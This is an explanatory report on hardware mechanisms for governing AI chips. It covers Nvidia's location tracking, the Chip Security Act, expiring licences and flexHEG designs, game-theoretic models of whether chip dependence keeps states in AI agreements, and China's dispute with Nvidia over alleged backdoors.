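Fleet Intelligence also tests whether anyone has altered a chip's built-in software. The chip produces a record of that software and signs it with its own key. A service run by Nvidia compares the record with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, every day or on request. The test works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though customers can still monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

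The location estimate combines such data with communications delay and other technical measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not published enough detail about the method for outsiders to judge how easily an owner could falsify the estimate.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House members, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies a chip's identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

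*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described Nvidia's compliance changes as a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter export controls. Nvidia had strong reasons to look cooperative because Congress was investigating its Chinese business and Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom American officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence.

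The requirement still leaves out many buyers. Nvidia's announcement does not mention governments, universities or companies that buy chips for their own use. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but a single large data centre can hold that many. A customer that violates the requirement might lose future deliveries, but its existing chips would keep working.

Some buyers may welcome tracking if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would use the tool if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". The American government already places similar conditions on missile sales, requiring buyers to accept yearly inspections.

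### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, which PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises, would have required exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification within 180 days. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if someone moved a chip to an unapproved place or tampered with it.

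The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. It gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism can use hardware, software or physical measures, and must show, as far as practicable, whether anyone has diverted the chip. The department could choose signal-based location checks, but it could also settle for regular inspections.

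Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This concern is reasonable, especially for equipment as portable as a server. An owner that had sold its chips might also borrow some for the day, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers or signed identities, as American officials do with missiles.

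The industry questions whether signal-based tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. By the end of November, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its own tracking tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

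Supporters say that tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without tracking, officials must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which help smugglers. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft of the bill, similarly begins by calling for American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide. Tracking would allow more exports only if US officials trusted the location data enough to approve sales that they would otherwise refuse.

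The act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July its supporters got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). It was probably one of the three chip bills that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to add to the final version of the defence bill. He had not signalled support for them before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

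If the act passes, its main requirement would be to detect diversion. Officials could trace a chip to Shenzhen, but it could keep working there, and they would have to rely on prosecuting the smugglers or refusing further sales to the original buyer.

### Licences that expire

A time-limited licence would give the supplier control over a chip, which tracking does not. In the offline licensing design, the manufacturer stores in each chip a key that identifies it and a way of checking the supplier's signature. The supplier signs a licence for that chip, valid for a set period or amount of computing. The owner loads the licence, and the chip securely counts how much of it has been used. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one.

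The owner can bring the licence into the building on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. Disconnecting the chip would not stop the supplier from disabling it, because the supplier only has to withhold the next licence. SpaceX has a similar power over Starlink terminals in Ukraine, which work only while the company's network accepts them. By contrast, an invader who seized ASML's machines in Taiwan might be able to prevent a remote shutdown by disconnecting them.

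The length of the licence determines how fast a cut-off works. If licences last 90 days and expire at evenly spaced times, half the chips stop within 45 days after the supplier stops renewing licences, and all of them stop within 90. One-week licences would stop the chips much sooner, but an error at the supplier's office could halt hospitals, banks and laboratories within days. One-year licences would allow more time to fix such an error, but they would also give a state up to a year to finish whatever it was using the chips for.

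A supplier could slow the chips instead of stopping them. If an expired licence reduced every chip to a tenth of its speed, a state with a million chips would have the equivalent of 100,000. It could keep essential services running but would need ten times as long to train a model. Slowing the chips would be less dangerous for civilians than stopping them, and perhaps easier to threaten.

Nvidia already sells software that works somewhat like this. It lets several virtual machines share one chip, and each virtual machine must borrow a licence for a limited time or its performance falls. But an owner can run the chip without that software, so the licensing protects Nvidia's income and gives no control over a determined state.

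Nvidia's earlier attempt to slow its own chips went badly. In 2021 it began to limit how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would reach gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that serves miners, said its program could unlock the cards fully. A government that stood to lose most of its computing would spend far more to remove a limit than miners who only wanted extra profit.

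A stronger version would put the check into the chip's circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would need a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them to restore the chip's full speed. The design is still on paper, and nobody has shown publicly how an AI chip built this way would withstand a well-funded attack. The owner would also have the chips for years and could ruin many of them while learning to defeat the blocks.

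An off-switch can also endanger the supplier's own side. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile states to exploit. Anyone who could block or corrupt licence renewals might stop American data centres as well as foreign ones. Using separate signing keys for each country would limit the damage, but there would be more keys to protect from theft.

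### Flexible guarantees

A plain licence can only allow the chip to run or stop it from running. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let the supplier or a group of governments set more detailed rules. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports on the idea.

The design centers on a second processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer. The processor could, for example, count the calculations in a training run and halt the run at an agreed limit. It could also prove to outsiders that the owner had kept to the limit without revealing the model or the data.

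*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers integrating the supervisor into new chips, adding it to existing equipment or changing only the software. The software approach would be quicker but easier to defeat. One option is an interlock, a barrier on the chip's data connections that the supervisor controls. Training a large model requires constant traffic between thousands of chips, so the supervisor could stop the training by blocking that traffic, without interfering with the chip's own circuits.

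*Toward a Global Regime* called flexHEGs "conceptual" in June 2025 and recommended working on offline licences and fixed sets at the same time, to reduce risk sooner and prepare for the fuller design. No AI chip with a flexHEG appears to be on sale at the end of 2026. A supervisor that checks every operation would have to keep up with some of the fastest processors ever made, and a mistake in its rules could stop legitimate work.

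If chipmakers adopted expiring licences or flexHEGs, the new chips would soon provide most of the world's computing power. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, chips installed before the change would make up about 30 per cent of the total after one year and 9 per cent after two. But designing and testing the hardware would probably take several years first, and buyers who expected the change could stockpile older chips, as Chinese factories have stockpiled lithography machines. Those chips would have no expiring licences, and most would still work several years later.

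## Would such dependence keep a state in an AI agreement?

Dependence on foreign AI chips could help keep a state in an agreement, but only if its government expected to keep the chips by complying and lose them by leaving. A government that feared losing the chips whatever it did would gain little by complying and might prefer never to join.

No AI agreement with such controls exists, so nobody has tested the idea directly. The closest test is a dispute between China and Nvidia. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged ways to track its chips and shut them down, and China has since limited how many Nvidia chips its companies may import.

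### The case for built-in dependence

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the argument in the most detail. Under what it calls a ruleset-based agreement, members' chips would not run certain computations, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the members had signed them cryptographically. If a government announced that it was leaving, its chips would continue to enforce the existing rules.

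Such dependence would slow a state's exit from an agreement but not prevent it. A state with its own chip factories could resume making chips without the controls, but that would take time and give the other members a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone.

Expiring licences would add a penalty to the delay, because a supplier could also disable the chips a state already had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such licences as a way of "digitising" export controls.

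### A simple model of joining and staying

The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- B is what a member gains by withdrawing, such as the freedom to train a forbidden model.
- C is what it loses if the supplier cuts off its chips.
- p is the chance of a cut-off after it withdraws.
- q is the chance of a cut-off even though it complies.
- V is the value of joining, before allowing for that last risk.

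A member that withdraws gains B, but its expected loss from a cut-off rises from qC to pC. It therefore stays if (p − q)C > B. A state outside the agreement joins if V > qC. For the agreement to attract a state and then hold it, C must satisfy both conditions:

B ÷ (p − q) < C < V ÷ q

The loss from a cut-off has to be large enough to deter withdrawal, but not so large that joining looks reckless. The table uses B = 20, V = 50 and p = 0.5.

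| Chance of a cut-off despite compliance (q) | C must be more than | C must be less than | Can the agreement work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.1 | 50 | 500 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 100 | 167 | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 0.4 | 200 | 125 | No |

A supplier that might also cut off compliant states weakens deterrence, because complying protects a member less, and makes states less willing to join. Making the chips more essential does not solve the problem, because a higher C also gives states more to fear from a wrongful cut-off. At q = 0.4, no value of C both deters violations and keeps states willing to join.

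The range disappears once q reaches pV ÷ (V + B), which is about 0.36 here. Whether the agreement can work therefore depends on the ratio of q to p, so a supplier can also help by punishing withdrawal more reliably. If p rose to 0.9, the agreement would work even at q = 0.4, for any C between 40 and 125. The temptation to leave may also grow. If a breakthrough in AI doubled B to 40, a member facing q = 0.3 would stay only if C were above 200, and no state would have joined with C that high.

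Governments have to guess p and q from how suppliers behave, and the American record is discouraging on both. The United States approved billions of dollars in arms sales to buyers it was still investigating for violations, which suggests a low p. Starshield slowed down in 2026 although the United States had never publicly accused Ukraine of breaking an agreement, which suggests that q is well above zero.

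Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a state outside the agreement has no licensed chips to lose and can manage without them. If outsiders could not buy advanced chips at all, V would be higher, and states would accept more risk to join.

### China's summons of Nvidia

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant material (Fortune, 2025).

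According to TRT World, the regulator gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

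Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely. Its subsequent blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

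Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a hidden switch is probably right. Nvidia knows its own chips, and its statement leaves much less room for such a switch than the Belgian general's remark that he had seen no sign of one in the F-35. Chinese engineers have also had plenty of H20s to examine. But Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny the charge, and a well-hidden weakness might escape inspection.

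But Nvidia's denial covers only the chips it has made so far, and the Chinese complaint was partly about what Congress might require next. In May 2025 Democratic congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose a law requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect (Newsroom America). The worry about tracking also looks fairly justified, since Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its location software.

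### What Beijing did next

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, partly because remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had offended senior officials. Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In September the newspaper reported that a Chinese regulator had told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

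In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, and the United States approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by July 2026 (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

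By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It let in the first H200s in August under case-by-case import licences, but most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by early November. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

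On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She did not say why or for how long, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before but was chief executive again by the end of the month, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). In early December Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, as Faisal noted.

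### Security fears or industrial policy?

Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips protect China from an American cut-off and Chinese chipmakers from competition. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s for training AI models but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. That gives Chinese chipmakers a large market where they can already compete. But it would also make sense if officials feared a shutdown, because halting inference would stop services that millions of people are using, while halting a training run would delay a company's work.

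Other evidence points more clearly to industrial policy. Beijing lets companies use most of their H200s abroad, where Washington could more easily put pressure on a data centre's owner. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product, with a total list price of over $35 billion. A government that believed Nvidia's chips contained a hidden switch would probably not want that many of them, although the companies' orders don't mean that Beijing will permit the imports.

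Industrial policy therefore probably explains more of the limits than belief in an existing backdoor does. That policy also serves China's security, because a domestic chip industry is its best protection against export bans, which Washington has used since 2022. Those bans give China reason to worry about American suppliers whether or not it believes a backdoor exists.

The protection is expensive. The H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips cannot yet match, and by the end of October an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan in China, about three times its price a year earlier. In the model's terms, Beijing is paying to keep C low. It accepts enough American chips to be useful, but apparently not so many that losing them would be crippling. Threatening to cut off supply would not easily keep a state that buys this way in an agreement.

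The dispute is still an imperfect test, because nobody was offering China an agreement. China stood to gain only access to chips one generation behind the best. A government might accept more dependence if its rivals accepted limits on their own AI in return. But Canada, a close American ally, has also been reluctant, and has kept its F-35 order under review since 2025.

### Sharing the keys

Several designs are meant to lower q by preventing any one supplier from deciding alone to disable a chip. In their technical report, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could require approval from a set number of parties, such as any three out of five, before accepting an update. Expiring licences could work the same way.

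The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Suppose five other states hold the keys to a member's chips, and each decides independently whether to renew the licence. Each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing if the member complies and an 80 per cent chance if the member withdraws. The last column uses the same B and V as before.

| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Cut-off despite compliance (q) | Cut-off after withdrawal (p) | Values of C that work |
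|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 67% | Nearly 100% | 61 to 74 |
| Any three | 6% | 94% | 23 to 863 |
| Any one | 0.03% | 33% | 61 to about 156,000 |

If the chips need all five signatures, any one state can shut them down, which makes joining very risky. If one signature is enough, compliant members are almost perfectly safe from a wrongful cut-off, but a state that leaves can keep its chips running as long as one key holder keeps signing. A majority rule works best in this example because wrongful cut-offs are unlikely and most states that withdraw still lose the use of their chips.

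Real governments do not decide independently, however. If three of the five key holders were close allies that always voted together, they would decide the outcome, and q would rise from 6 to 20 per cent. China would gain little protection from a system in which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held three of the five keys.

Aarne and Petrie mention a version in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough to keep chips running, so disabling anyone's chips would require all of those states to agree. This would protect the major states very well, but a state with its own key could leave the agreement and keep licensing its own chips. The threat of disablement would therefore work only against states without a key.

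Aarne and Petrie also consider how one state might coerce the others. If all members had to approve new rules every three months, any of them could refuse to sign and let everyone's chips lock up. They would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But with only three members, two could still combine against the third. If a single signature were enough, a state could secretly extend old, looser rules for some of its own data centres after publicly agreeing to stricter ones.

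### An international body and published rules

Members could instead give the decision to an international body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a system in which exporters of AI chips and their main components would need a licence from an international authority. It concludes that this system would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break it. The risk is greatest if that country is home to the chip designer or the factory, because its government could order the company to ignore the authority.

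Shared ownership may not help much. For example, SWIFT, a Belgian-based messaging cooperative owned by banks, suspended some Iranian banks in 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions, even though European governments opposed those sanctions. To be more independent, an AI body would probably need its own staff, physical control of the keys, and chips that the manufacturer could not update alone.

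*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to find an entity that all the major powers would trust with such authority. It proposes making the chip itself the trusted third party, with an open design that anyone could examine. States would then have to trust the chip's design instead of an entity's officials.

Published rules would also help, because a member could see what would lead to a cut-off, who would decide and how much notice it would get. They would also make a wrongful cut-off easier to recognise. Ukraine could not establish who had slowed its Starshield terminals. Digital signatures would leave better evidence, because anyone can verify that a key holder approved an update. But Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a key holder did not secretly sign another update is much harder. That would probably require evidence from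 every device containing a copy of the key.

Members might also want a guarantee that nobody will later change the rules to single them out. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that would reject unfair future rules, but they find it difficult to define unfairness precisely enough for a chip to detect it.

### Letting buyers inspect the mechanism

A buyer might trust a disabling mechanism more if its own engineers could examine it. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every thousand finished devices, and photographing some of their circuits in detail to compare them with the approved design. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, but the chance would be under 10 per cent if there were only 100.

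Inspecting a sample of chips would do little to catch a flaw in the approved design. A supplier that wanted to be able to shut down a whole country's chips would probably put the weakness in the design, and every chip would then pass inspection. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that rival states design the mechanism together and justify each choice to one another.

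States that trust each other too little for that could each build a security processor, and every chip would carry both. Aarne and Petrie imagine that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. If the two processors gave different results, the device would lock, so neither side could cheat secretly. But either side could presumably stop the chips by making its own processor give wrong results. The design would reduce the fear of backdoors but might increase the risk of a shutdown.

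Another safeguard limits the damage from a cut-off rather than its likelihood. Even after a cut-off, chips could still run in small groups or do work that the authorities had previously approved, such as running a model known to be safe. A wrongful cut-off would then spare many hospitals and banks. However, this lowers C for everyone, so it makes leaving less damaging as well as joining safer. Aarne and Petrie also expect this safeguard to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

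None of these designs can show that a government would accept the mechanism. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which were the main issues in the H20 dispute.

### Would it bind the strongest states?

Built-in dependence restrains buyers much more than suppliers. If American companies supplied every member's chips and the American government held the keys, the United States could leave the agreement without losing any computing. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing. A state that was falling behind could use this power to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

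A mutual veto would give the United States a reason to stay in the agreement, but Congress would have to let foreign governments disable American data centres. A veto limited to unusually large training runs would be easier to accept, although Aarne and Petrie say it would be harder to build.

Members may also doubt that anyone would carry out a threat to shut down a country's chips, because a shutdown could harm people who had no part in their government's decision. A threat to slow the chips in stages would be more believable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes designs that destroy a chip by blowing microscopic fuses when someone tampers with it. That may deter tampering, but it would be a poor response to a withdrawal, because nobody could offer to undo the damage.

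A state that can make enough advanced chips at home has much less to lose from a cut-off. It might also treat the shutdown of its data centres as an attack and retaliate. It is uncertain whether international law would allow a supplier to disable equipment that another state owns.

Aarne and Petrie's own model suggests that strong states might stay for a different reason. It has two rival powers and no cut-offs. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an AI race is worth U. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that ruins both. If d is the chance of such a catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, cooperation is stable when:

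U × (1 − d) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state should leave the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. In this model, members stay because they fear the race, and the loss of chips plays no part. Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe for everyone. A state that would rather lose to a rival than see a catastrophe has more reason to race than the model implies.

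Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if it relied on verification alone rather than built-in enforcement. Under a verification-based agreement, states could prove what their chips had been used for, but the chips would not block any use. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that had secretly learned to defeat the controls could advance quickly while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for the case where a few hours of forbidden computing could give a state a decisive advantage, which they do not currently find very plausible.
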